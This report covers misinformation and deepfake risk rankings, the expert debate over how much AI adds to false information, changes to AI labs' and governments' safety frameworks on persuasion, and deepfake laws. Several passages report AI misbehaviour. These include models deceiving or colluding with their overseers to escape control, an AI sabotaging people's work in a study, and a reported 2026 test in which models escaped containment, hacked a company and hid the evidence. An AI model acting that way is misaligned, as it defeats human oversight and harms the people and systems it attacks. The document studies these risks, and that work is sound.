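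Misinformation ranked first, with an average score of 4.7. About 16% of respondents gave it a 7, but nearly half gave it 4 or less. War between states ranked fifth with 4.2, only half a point lower.

| Report | People surveyed | Misinformation's rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,490 | 1st | 5th |
| 2025 | More than 900 | 1st | 5th |
| 2026 | 1,302 | 2nd | 4th |

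Respondents to the 2025 survey again ranked misinformation as the top risk over the next two years, according to IISD's *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon*. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), it fell behind "geoeconomic confrontation", meaning tariffs, sanctions and similar measures. Geoeconomic confrontation had climbed eight places after a year of uncertainty over trade, but respondents expected it to drop to 19th over ten years. Misinformation had risen even further, from 16th in the 2023 report to first in 2024, during the year ChatGPT became famous.

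The rankings therefore seem to follow the news fairly closely. That may be sensible, since news can reflect real changes in risk, but disasters that don't happen get little coverage. Well before the Forum ran its latest survey in August and September 2025, researchers had published evidence that deepfakes did not decide the 2024 elections. Misinformation still fell only one place in the two-year ranking, and it rose one place in the ten-year ranking.

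Changes to a World Economic Forum survey make concern about AI-generated misinformation appear to have collapsed. In 2023 the survey asked people to choose up to five of 20 dangers that might cause a global crisis in the coming year, and 53% chose AI-generated misinformation. Two years later people could choose only one of 33 dangers, and 7% chose misinformation, which the survey no longer specified as AI-generated.

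The Forum separately asks more than 11,000 business leaders about threats to their own countries. In the 2024 report, they ranked misinformation first in India, sixth in the United States, 11th in Britain and 22nd in South Africa, although all four countries were expecting elections. By the 2026 report, misinformation had risen to third in the United States and Britain and dropped out of India's top five. It ranked first in only four countries, including Romania, where an election had been annulled.

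### Consultants don't all agree either

Eurasia Group, which advises investors and companies on political risk, publishes a list of top risks each January. It describes *The Top Risks of 2025* (2025) as a forecast of the political risks "most likely to play out" that year. The first two were a breakdown of international order and the concentration of power around President Trump. For 2026, it put a "political revolution" in the United States first. None of the first eight titles is about false information.

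Eurasia Group ranks AI eighth on its 2026 list. Part of its argument in *AI eats its users* is financial: investors expect a revolution, but only about 10% of American firms were using AI to produce goods and services. The Forum, by contrast, emphasizes synthetic content. The two lists measure different things, however. Eurasia Group's president and chairman forecast events over one year, while the Forum averages many people's views of severity over two years. Disinformation could also be contributing to the political risks at the top of Eurasia Group's list without having its own entry.

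The World Economic Forum's respondents make a similar distinction. In 2026 they ranked misinformation second over two years and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th, but they ranked the AI risk fifth over ten years. The Forum suggests that they see AI's harms either as distant or as part of other risks. They were also less worried about technology in general than about geopolitics, and 32% expected the next two years to be calm or stable for technology. Respondents can rank misinformation that high without expecting a technological catastrophe soon.

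### The case against alarm

A month before the Forum's 2024 ranking, the defence analyst Peter Carlyon called deepfakes "a drop in the ocean" of disinformation in RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023). He argued first that they were hard and expensive to make. A famous fake of Tom Cruise had taken months of training, expensive processors and a skilled impersonator. Putting false captions on old footage was far easier, and someone had done this to make Kim Jong-un appear to blame Joe Biden for the war between Israel and Hamas.

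Carlyon also argued that people are "remarkably skilled" at spotting fakes. In a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a leading detection program gave a deepfake of Vladimir Putin an 8% chance of being artificial, while human participants put it at 70%. The participants could consider whether Putin would behave like that. But this is one clip of a world-famous person, and background knowledge helps much less in judging a stranger or a street scene.

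Carlyon argues that many people share deepfakes without believing them. Millions viewed a crude image of football fans in Madrid with a giant Palestinian flag because they liked its message. The Russian state broadcaster RT labelled its deepfake of Western leaders struggling over sanctions as parody. If nobody is deceived, better detection won't change much. Such fakes can still damage a reputation, though, as the warning experiments showed.

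Critics of the Forum's ranking had more evidence after the 2024 elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that the predicted outsized effects "did not happen" and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Motyl and Gurley argued in *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* that much of the year's most influential material showed real events. *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (Schneier on Security, 2024) quotes Bruce Schneier as saying that "the apocalypse hasn't happened".

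*Misleading Panic over Misinformation*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, compares fear of misinformation to past moral panics in which elites worried about giving ordinary people a wider voice. It also describes the Forum's top risk as misinformation powered by AI, although the category covered false information of every kind. Evidence that AI added little in 2024 therefore doesn't show that false information as a whole had little effect. Evidence from elections also doesn't settle how false information affects public health or relations between countries.

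### The case for concern

In February 2024, the researchers van der Linden, McIntyre and Lewandowsky answered the sceptics in *Disinformation threatens global elections*. They pointed out that nearly 70% of Republicans in 2022 still believed the 2020 election had been stolen from Donald Trump, and asked how millions of people would have acquired that belief without Trump's claims. They also cited the attack on the US Capitol as evidence that such beliefs can lead to violence.

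This is strong evidence that disinformation can do serious political damage, but it gives little reason to worry about deepfakes, since a president spread the claim without them. The two groups of researchers are partly arguing about different things, because Van der Linden and colleagues mainly defend the view that false claims matter, while the sceptics' best evidence is about how much AI adds to them.

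Their statistics on voting are less convincing. Among people who had voted for Barack Obama, 89% of those who believed no fake news about Hillary Clinton voted for her in 2016, compared with 17% of those who believed at least two fake headlines. People who already disliked Clinton would have been more likely to believe the headlines, and van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't prove causation.

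They also cite an estimate that personalised ads written by language models could persuade at least several thousand of every 100,000 people targeted, and note that nearly 25% of elections have margins under 3%. A campaign that reached 10% of voters and switched 3% of them to its side would move 0.3% of all votes and change the margin by 0.6 percentage points. If close margins are spread evenly between 0 and 3 points, about 5% of elections have margins under 0.6 points. The campaign would support the trailing side in roughly half of those, so it would reverse about one election in 40.

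At that rate, one or two of the 65 or more national elections of 2024 would have had a different result, and researchers might never find out which. But the 10% figure is invented, and the true number is probably lower because people counted as "persuaded" may not change their votes and opponents can use the same tools.

Researchers still disagree about how serious a threat misinformation is. Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'* cites two articles from the same issue of *Nature*, one calling misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think and the other reporting that exposure to it was low.

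### Why reasonable people give different answers

In its 2026 report, the Forum treats concern about deepfakes as evidence of their effect. It says deepfakes have begun to have more influence on politics, and names seven countries whose recent elections "had to contend with" them. It then cites research in which 87% of people in Britain were concerned about deepfakes affecting elections. This evidence shows that deepfakes exist and that people worry about them, but it doesn't measure whether they changed anyone's vote.

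A survey of concern can also increase the concern it measures. Trijsburg (2025), in *Disinformation in 2024 was rife, and it's likely to bring more risks*, introduced the Forum's next ranking with the words "It's official." Readers who mistake a poll of opinions for a finding about the world may become more worried, and some of them may answer the next poll.

The Forum has a reasonable defence. Its managing director, Saadia Zahidi, writes in the 2026 preface that the report examines worst cases and "does not offer predictions". Planning for a bad outcome is different from estimating a typical one. Suppose a company has a 1 in 500 chance each year of losing $25 million to a faked video call. It will almost certainly lose nothing this year, but its expected loss is $50,000, so a call-back rule that costs $10,000 and prevents most such thefts is worth the money. A researcher who finds no effect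 on most companies and a consultant who recommends the rule can both be right.

That reasoning justifies a precaution for a particular client, but it can't show that misinformation is the most severe risk in the world, because every other risk has a worst case too. The Forum also hasn't always reasoned this way. In 2024 it predicted that synthetic content "will manipulate individuals, damage economies and fracture societies" within two years.

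Specialists likewise differ in which outcomes they picture. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, one expert imagined a viral AI-generated post about a country's trade balance leading to tariffs worth trillions of dollars. Another thought the biggest risk from false information was lawsuits, with "meaningful/moderate" penalties for companies.

Commercial interest probably makes some of the warnings stronger. The Forum produced its 2024 report with Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consultancy, and Zurich Insurance Group, both of which profit when companies take risks seriously. It produced the 2026 report alone, and misinformation ranked almost as high, so the partners' influence can't explain much of the ranking.

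Sellers of detection software have a more direct interest. Their pitch depends on two claims, that people can't recognise fakes and that the software can. Experiments largely support the first claim for recent video, but the Purdue tests give buyers good reason to doubt the second.

Academics also have interests that could affect their advice. Van der Linden and colleagues recommend "prebunking", warning people about a manipulative tactic before they encounter it, and they built a prebunking game for the US Department of Homeland Security. Their evidence still deserves consideration, but people who didn't design the method should test it too.

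### Common ground, and a dispute over remedies

The sceptics' main arguments don't apply to fraud, which needs no mass audience, and Carlyon's commentary is about disinformation rather than theft. The Forum warned in 2024 about new crimes such as sexual deepfakes and stock market manipulation, and case reports since then support the warning about sexual deepfakes.

The Forum also shares its critics' fear of censorship. Its 2024 report warned that governments might use the fight against falsehood to decide what counts as true, and noted that Twitter and YouTube had agreed to remove links to a BBC documentary in India. Cato would agree with much of that passage, though it would prefer to give users more control over what they see. The Forum recognised the liar's dividend too, observing that merely asking whether something is fabricated may be enough to cast doubt on it.

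Consultants and academic researchers disagree more about teaching people to resist false information. The Forum recommends digital literacy programmes. Carlyon cites research in which media literacy had surprisingly little effect on whether people shared disinformation, which makes sense if they share it for its message. Van der Linden and colleagues report better results for prebunking, which reduced belief in election fraud and helped people distinguish true claims from false ones in a study in the United States and Brazil.

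A warning's wording seems to matter. Later experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky showed that general warnings can also make genuine evidence less convincing. Van der Linden and colleagues give an example of a much more specific warning from early 2022, when the American government revealed that Russia planned to film a staged atrocity with actors as a pretext for invading Ukraine. Russia still invaded, using a different pretext.

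### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, January 2024: false information may "radically disrupt" elections in several economies within two years | Romania annulled one vote over alleged coordinated promotion; nobody has traced a national result to a deepfake |
| World Economic Forum, January 2024: sexual deepfakes will proliferate within two years | Grok produced sexualised images on a huge scale around the end of 2025 |
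| RAND, December 2023: convincing deepfakes cost too much for most propagandists | A month later, someone cloned President Biden's voice for $1 |
| RAND, December 2023: people are very good at spotting fakes | In November 2025, viewers classified 62.5% of video clips correctly |
| RAND, December 2023: deepfakes are a small part of disinformation | True of the 2024 elections; less certain since |

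Some forecasts were too vague to test. The computer scientist Hany Farid wrote in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* that AI-generated misinformation would "definitely impact" the election by an unknown amount, which would be true if it changed a single vote. The Forum's forecast is nearly as hard to disprove because it uses the word "may", though its two-year deadline allows a comparison with events.

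Carlyon was right about the elections of 2024, but partly for the wrong reasons. If cost had been the main constraint on propagandists, they should have used the cheap tools available that year to make a flood of deceptive fakes, and they didn't. This favours Simon, Altay and Mercier's explanation that demand was already saturated. Carlyon had also found convincing deepfakes "curiously absent" in war, but by mid-2025 they were reaching very large audiences there.

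## How laboratories, governments and leading researchers have redescribed AI catastrophe since 2023

An AI company that lists a danger in its safety framework usually promises to test for it. These lists have changed several times since 2023. OpenAI included mass persuasion, removed it, and later restored it in a weaker form. Google DeepMind left it out at first and added it later. Cyberattacks and biological weapons stayed on both companies' lists, and both began to pay more attention to AI systems that might deceive their own developers.

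### Deception and extinction in the warnings of 2023

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. By early May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, had retired from Google so he could speak more freely. O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, reports that Hinton had recently changed his mind about how well AI systems could reason. He expected them to learn to manipulate people by reading novels and Machiavelli, so they could "get us to pull levers" even without direct control over anything.

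Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, had warned for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data. He told O'Brien that his main concern now was that people would use chatbots to "destabilize democracies", mount cyberattacks and spread disinformation. Deepfakes mostly fall under this concern about people using AI to deceive others, rather than Hinton's concern about AI that deceives people for its own purposes.

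Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed the extinction statement of May 30, 2023 (Goudarzi, 2023). The statement didn't describe how AI might cause extinction, so signing it didn't commit anyone to a view about deepfakes. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi classed misinformation among AI's "obvious effects" and systems with human-like abilities among the more hypothetical dangers.

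By October, Bengio was writing mainly about more hypothetical risks. His essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes the threat to democracy from "rogue AIs", powerful systems that would carry out harmful goals whether or not anyone intended the result. He proposed an international network of laboratories to research safe and defensive AI. He also acknowledged that researchers like himself find it psychologically hard to accept that their work might do severe harm. His emphasis had changed since his newspaper interview five months earlier, but this doesn't prove that he had stopped worrying about disinformation, because an essay and an interview give a writer room for different things.

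At the end of 2023, governments still counted deception of the public among the serious risks of AI. That November, at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain, they issued the Bletchley Declaration. It concentrated on the most advanced models, and on deliberate misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity, but also named disinformation as a risk that such models might amplify. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted the country's new AI Safety Institute to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent later recalled.

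### OpenAI's persuasion scale

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed persuasion as one of four dangers the company would track, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. It rated persuasion by comparing a model's output with human-made content, because a model could produce content of the same quality at almost no cost.

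| Level | What the model can match | Consequence OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | An op-ed in a reputable paper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Help for biased journalism, campaigns and typical scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Nothing human: it can persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest | A weapon for controlling nations |

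OpenAI promised not to release a model that rated above medium after safeguards, and not to develop one further if it rated above high. Under that promise, it could not have released a model capable of swinging a national election until safeguards brought the rating down to medium. Typical scams fell in the medium category, so help with ordinary fraud would not have stopped a release.

The scale fits deepfakes poorly. It covers "static and interactive" content, which could include a fabricated video, but its examples are mostly articles, podcasts and conversations. A scammer using a cloned voice also doesn't need a good argument. The employee who sent Arup's money to criminals was following what seemed to be the boss's instruction, which a model with ordinary powers of persuasion could have written.

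### Why OpenAI dropped it

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two reasons: many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and persuasion did not meet the company's new criteria. OpenAI did not specify which criterion it failed.

OpenAI's criteria that harm be "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable seem the more likely explanation. Propaganda is not new, and a country usually has some time to respond to it. A higher threshold for harm is probably not the whole explanation, because the financial threshold was the same as in 2023. OpenAI now defined severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Deaths and dollars are also a poor measure of a stolen election, which was the main danger on the old scale.

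OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI was also helping to develop C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image or video came from, and supporting state legislation on the same subject. Such records can help people recognise a deepfake, but they are a poor match for the 2023 scale because they do nothing about a persuasive chatbot, whose users already know they are talking to an AI.

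In 2023 OpenAI had included tests of deception and social engineering in its persuasion category. Part of that category survived in 2025 in a new second tier of "research categories", dangers that OpenAI would study but not yet track. One of these, "undermining safeguards", includes a model deceiving people or colluding with the AI systems that oversee it in order to escape control. Another, long-range autonomy, includes a model manipulating people during a cyberattack it carries out without human direction. Neither tier covered people using AI to persuade or deceive a country's public.

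Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to the end of required safety tests for fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose), but he was happy overall that the company had updated the document.

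### How manipulation came back

Three months later, the EU's Code of Practice listed harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory with a highly advanced model must assess. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a developer has to identify each risk, estimate its likelihood and severity, and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process until every risk is acceptable. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists Bengio as chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code, so he had not dropped the subject of manipulation when he turned to rogue AI.

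Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the use of AI to speed up AI research, but not manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2024). The company added manipulation in the third version, in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, describe a model that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. They say the addition puts into practice the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. The EU Code, published two months before the third version, may also have influenced the decision, though they don't give it as a reason.

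Google's definition applies to changes in belief "over the course of interactions with the model", so it leaves out most deepfakes. If 50 million people watched a fake video of a massacre made with a Google model, the viewers would not have interacted with the model. A phone call from an AI agent with a cloned voice is more likely to qualify, because the victim talks to the model.

The company's tests have the same focus. When it added the category, it told Axios that it had developed a new set of evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Researchers record each participant's attitude, then randomly assign them to a condition without AI or to one of two AI conditions, with explicit or non-explicit steering (Google DeepMind, 2026). Afterwards they measure the participant's attitude again, check for changes in behaviour,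 and explain what the study was about. They assess both how well a model manipulates people and how inclined it is to try. This is a sensible way to study conversation, but it can't show how well a model makes fake recordings.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory". It recommends the same level of protection against model theft as for the biological and cyber thresholds, but for different reasons. Google argues that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself, so very costly security would not be worth the loss of innovation. This version also introduced lower warning levels, meant to catch significant but less extreme risks sooner. It includes one for weapons and one for models that might evade human oversight, but none for manipulation.

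Google's argument about speed is reasonable for propaganda, which people can investigate and answer. It would not hold for a fake report of a missile attack, which a president might have only minutes to check, but that case is largely outside Google's definition.

OpenAI restored the category in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy California's law and the EU Code. The framework's definition of harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, so political deepfakes fit it much better than they fit Google's definition. The EU Code is the most likely reason for the category's return, because California's law doesn't list manipulation as a catastrophic risk.

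However, OpenAI's commitments on manipulation are weak. The framework sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from the other risks, but says its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage. It also thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That is partly right, because no test can reveal which political party will misuse a model. But monitoring only finds a campaign that has already started, and OpenAI cannot monitor someone who uses another company's model.

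OpenAI now uses two definitions of catastrophe. The one in its legal document includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The one in its own framework, which OpenAI says "remains the foundation" of its approach, has a financial threshold at least 200 times higher. The Consumer Federation's estimate of annual losses from AI-enabled fraud in the United States would pass the lower threshold if a year of fraud counted as a single incident, but would fall far short of the higher one.

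### Britain's change of name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the new name reflects a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle's department would address through other programmes.

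Two of the main harms of deepfakes therefore stayed within the institute's remit, and Kyle created a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Sunak had named misinformation, which includes political deception, as part of the institute's work, but Kyle's letter doesn't mention it. Kyle wrote that the change matched public expectations, which is hard to reconcile with a 2023 survey in which disinformation was among the British public's three most common concerns about AI.

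Officials denied that much had changed. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Fortune (2025) that its focus "from the start has been on security", and Kyle said its work would stay the same. The 2023 remit makes these claims hard to accept in full. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes specialists who saw a turn from safety towards national security, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society.

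Kyle also gave economic growth as a motive for the changes, but he still included the more speculative dangers. In his letter he cites Bengio's international report on AI safety and warns that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

### The international report of 2026

Bengio has chaired two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. It still covers deepfakes, and the first two of its eight risks are AI-generated content and crime, and influence and manipulation, although the order isn't a ranking.

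Bengio and colleagues' chapter on generated content is mainly about harm to individuals. It cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. Some of them may have been mistaken, and other respondents may not know that such images of them exist. The chapter also cites an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, but this doesn't measure how many people watch them or how much harm they do.

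Bengio and colleagues report a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. This is better evidence for the danger of voice fraud than the experiment in which listeners marked the artificial parts of recordings, because it measures how often people make the mistake that a fraudster relies on. In another study, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people identified from 10.7% to only 21.6%. But Bengio and colleagues stress that most evidence of harm comes from collections of incidents, and that nobody has reliable figures for how often such crimes occur.

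Their chapter on manipulation covers more dangers than propaganda. Discussing trivia questions with an AI shifted people's beliefs about the answers by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for discussing them with another person. In a study of sabotage, 108 people worked through realistic scenarios with 40,000 words of documents. Half an hour with an AI that was trying to cause errors raised their error rate by 40 points, although the study did not compare the AI with a human saboteur. The same abilities can also do good. Three exchanges with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points among 2,190 participants.

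A model as persuasive as an ordinary person would rate medium on OpenAI's 2023 scale. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI has reached at least that level in experiments, but that evidence from real life is limited. The effects may stay small because persuading people is difficult and distributing content is costly, which is close to what Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023. Bengio and colleagues also note that an AI system could manipulate people to escape human oversight. Hinton's concern from 2023 and Bengio's earlier one now appear in the same chapter.

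### The hacking incidents and the calls to slow down

In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real companies during tests. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) describes the most dramatic case, which OpenAI disclosed in August. Its models escaped a closed testing environment and reached the internet. About 700 AI agents then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide the evidence while trying to complete the test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed other attacks, in which the models already had internet access, sometimes by accident.

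The developers had removed safeguards for all these tests, so the incidents are poor evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, but much better evidence that a model can do real damage while pursuing an assigned task. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology warned that vague instructions might next lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals. The agents also tried to deceive people, but their targets were the people monitoring them rather than voters.

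In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Altman acknowledged that AI could go "very badly", and Elon Musk pointed to his own 2014 warning that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Musk had held this view for years and had signed the open letter of March 2023, but it was new for the heads of the leading laboratories to ask for a slowdown. Building frontier models more slowly would do little about deepfakes, because people can make them with much weaker tools.

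### A shift with exceptions

The documents show a shift towards cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous AI, but not a steady retreat from deception.

| Date | Document or decision | Main dangers | Deception of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Extinction, by unspecified means | Not mentioned |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Misuse, loss of control, cybersecurity | Mentioned as a risk AI may amplify |
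| December 2023 | First framework of OpenAI | Cyberattacks, weapons, autonomy, persuasion | One of four tracked dangers |
| May 2024 | First framework of Google DeepMind | Autonomy, biosecurity, cyberattacks, AI research | Absent |
| February 2025 | New British remit in Kyle | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime | Fraud included; misinformation not mentioned |
| April 2025 | Second framework of OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI | Removed |
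| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | One of four compulsory risks |
| September 2025 | Third framework announced by Flynn and colleagues | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Included, but only through interaction with a model |
| February 2026 | International report by Bengio and colleagues | Eight emerging risks | Subject of two chapters |
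| May 2026 | Legal framework of OpenAI | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Included, without capability tiers |

Deception of the public was least recognised as a catastrophic risk in the spring of 2025, when both companies' frameworks and Kyle's account of the British institute's work omitted it. It has since returned to all the lists that the EU Code influences. But what developers must do about a risk matters more than whether it is listed, and the requirements for manipulation remain much weaker than those for other risks. OpenAI has defined in detail what would count as a dangerous cyber capability, but has not done so for manipulation.

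Some of this gap is justified. A tester can set a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds, but the effect of propaganda depends on its audience, its timing and what opponents do. The gap doesn't show that companies have found manipulation harmless, and it may leave them slow to notice if models become much more persuasive.

### Who disagrees

Several prominent dissenters think warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. LeCun, then at Meta, publicly rejected both the open letter and the extinction statement in 2023. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who helped invent the design behind modern language models, told O'Brien that the idea of models gaining access to nuclear weapons and causing extinction harmed practical policy. Even after the hacking incidents, Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University told ABC News that existential risk received media attention "disproportionate to its likelihood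 of happening". Peter Slattery, a researcher on the Delphi study, took the danger more seriously but was unsure whether AI could improve itself in a runaway cycle.

Others objected mainly to what the warnings left out. Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team, criticised Hinton in 2023 for "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and pornography made of women without their consent. Google had forced out Mitchell and her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of language models. Mitchell was angry that Hinton had not spoken up while he had influence there. The linguist Emily Bender accused AI companies of using talk of monsters to distract from their own conduct, including polluting the information ecosystem. Mitchell's complaint about sexual images looks stronger since Grok was used to make them, but it concerns priorities and doesn't show that Hinton was wrong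 about the future.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and institutions adapted to them slowly. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict who may build powerful models. They think gradual harms such as lost trust, a weaker press and democratic decline deserve more attention than an AI takeover. They also examined 78 election deepfakes from 2024 and doubt that deepfakes have decided elections. Still, they give damage to public information a higher relative priority than many people who fear extinction do.

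Kapoor contributed to the 2026 international report as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser, though contributors did not have to endorse all of it. The report found that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which is awkward for their argument that adoption will be slow. They can reply that chatting with an AI is a much smaller step than letting it run a company or an army.

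The hacking incidents are a harder test of the view that AI is a normal technology. When a misconfigured test gave a model internet access, Kapoor and Narayanan could reasonably call it an ordinary engineering failure with an ordinary remedy. But OpenAI's models escaped an environment that was supposed to contain them. The case for treating AI as a normal technology will be stronger if better containment prevents further escapes as models improve. If models keep escaping, Hinton's fear of systems that outsmart their makers will look much more justified, whatever happens with deepfakes.

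## The "Wild West" argument in policy debate

In September 2023 Caleb Burns, a lawyer for the Republican Party, was warning clients that deepfake political advertising was the "Wild West". Bloomberg Government's *Deepfake Political Ads Are ‘Wild West’ for Campaign Lawyers* (2023) shows that other campaign lawyers were equally pessimistic. Nobody could trace many of the fakes, so there was often no one to sue. Most campaigns couldn't afford a lawsuit, and judges dislike ruling on political speech shortly before a vote. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) had just asked for public comments on regulating deepfakes in ads, and 50 members of Congress had urged it to act.

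Western imagery has since accompanied quite different proposals in Congress. Farid (2024), in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, sorted deepfakes under the headings "The Good" and "The Bad and The Ugly", and asked senators for safeguards at every stage from creation to distribution. A May 2025 Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, took its title from the same film. Senators used it largely to promote the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give people a property right over AI replicas of themselves (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). The title of a July 2026 hearing described deepfakes and chatbots as "the New Frontier of Senior Fraud". These titles suggest danger and novelty, but unlike Burns's phrase they don't imply that no law applies.

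### What the comparison implies

In the 1990s people mostly used the same image to argue *against* regulation. *Western Frontier or Feudal Society?* (Yen 2002) collects examples of scholars, newspapers and activists comparing the internet to an American West where open land and weak government supposedly produced freedom and prosperity. In 1998 the law professor Andrew Morriss rejected the "Wild West" as a justification for state intervention and hoped the internet would turn out just like it. Since Burns used the comparison to describe a danger and Morriss used it to describe an opportunity, it can't settle whether a new law is a good idea.

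Yen's objection was that Morriss's West came from popular culture. The real one included violence, theft and exploitation that effective law might have prevented.

How much such images influence policy is uncertain. Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 analogies for AI, including "frontier", which may imply a wild space with little organised oversight. The word also appears in the full title of California's SB 53. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies more than those who read about it as a "virus", but a majority of the second group still favoured those policies.

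The "Wild West" comparison also suggests that the lawlessness is temporary. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, says the internet is changing as the old frontier did when gambling halls closed and formal policing slowly replaced vigilantes. The same may happen with deepfakes, but only if legislators and police act, and they would have to do so while the technology keeps changing.

Finally, the image suggests a sheriff, who catches outlaws one at a time. That suits someone cloning a president's voice better than it suits a trade in which a few companies supply tools to millions of people. Yen proposed comparing the internet to feudal society, in which a few lords own the estates where everyone else lives, which draws attention to the companies. In *Revisiting the Western Frontier* (2020), Yen admitted that he had underestimated the lords' power, and worried that the most powerful lord might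 be the government. Both concerns apply to deepfake laws that would make companies monitor their users.

### Which laws applied, and when

Some laws already applied to deepfakes, contrary to the claim that none did. Fraud law had always covered fraud committed with a cloned voice, and Burns himself listed defamation, copyright and privacy law as possible remedies. Farid notes that federal law already banned computer-generated images "virtually indistinguishable" from a child engaged in sexual conduct, although a fake nude might not meet that description. By April 2023, ten American states had banned some deepfakes, mainly pornography, and Texas and California had laws against deepfakes of candidates, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated deepfakes are moving fast. Policymakers can't keep up* (2023). China had regulated synthetic media nationally since January 2023, eight months before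 the Burns interview.

| In force from | Law | Who must act | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | China's synthetic-media rules | Companies that offer the tools | Label realistic fakes, verify users' identities, tell users to get consent before editing a face or voice |
| May 2025 | US TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal part | Anyone who publishes images | Don't knowingly publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent |
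| May 2026 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal part | Online platforms | Remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request |
| August 2026 | Labelling duties in the EU's AI Act | AI providers, and organisations that publish deepfakes | Mark AI output so that software can detect it; disclose deepfakes |
| December 2026 | EU ban on "nudification" apps | Companies that supply or use them | No AI systems for undressing people without consent or making child sexual abuse material |

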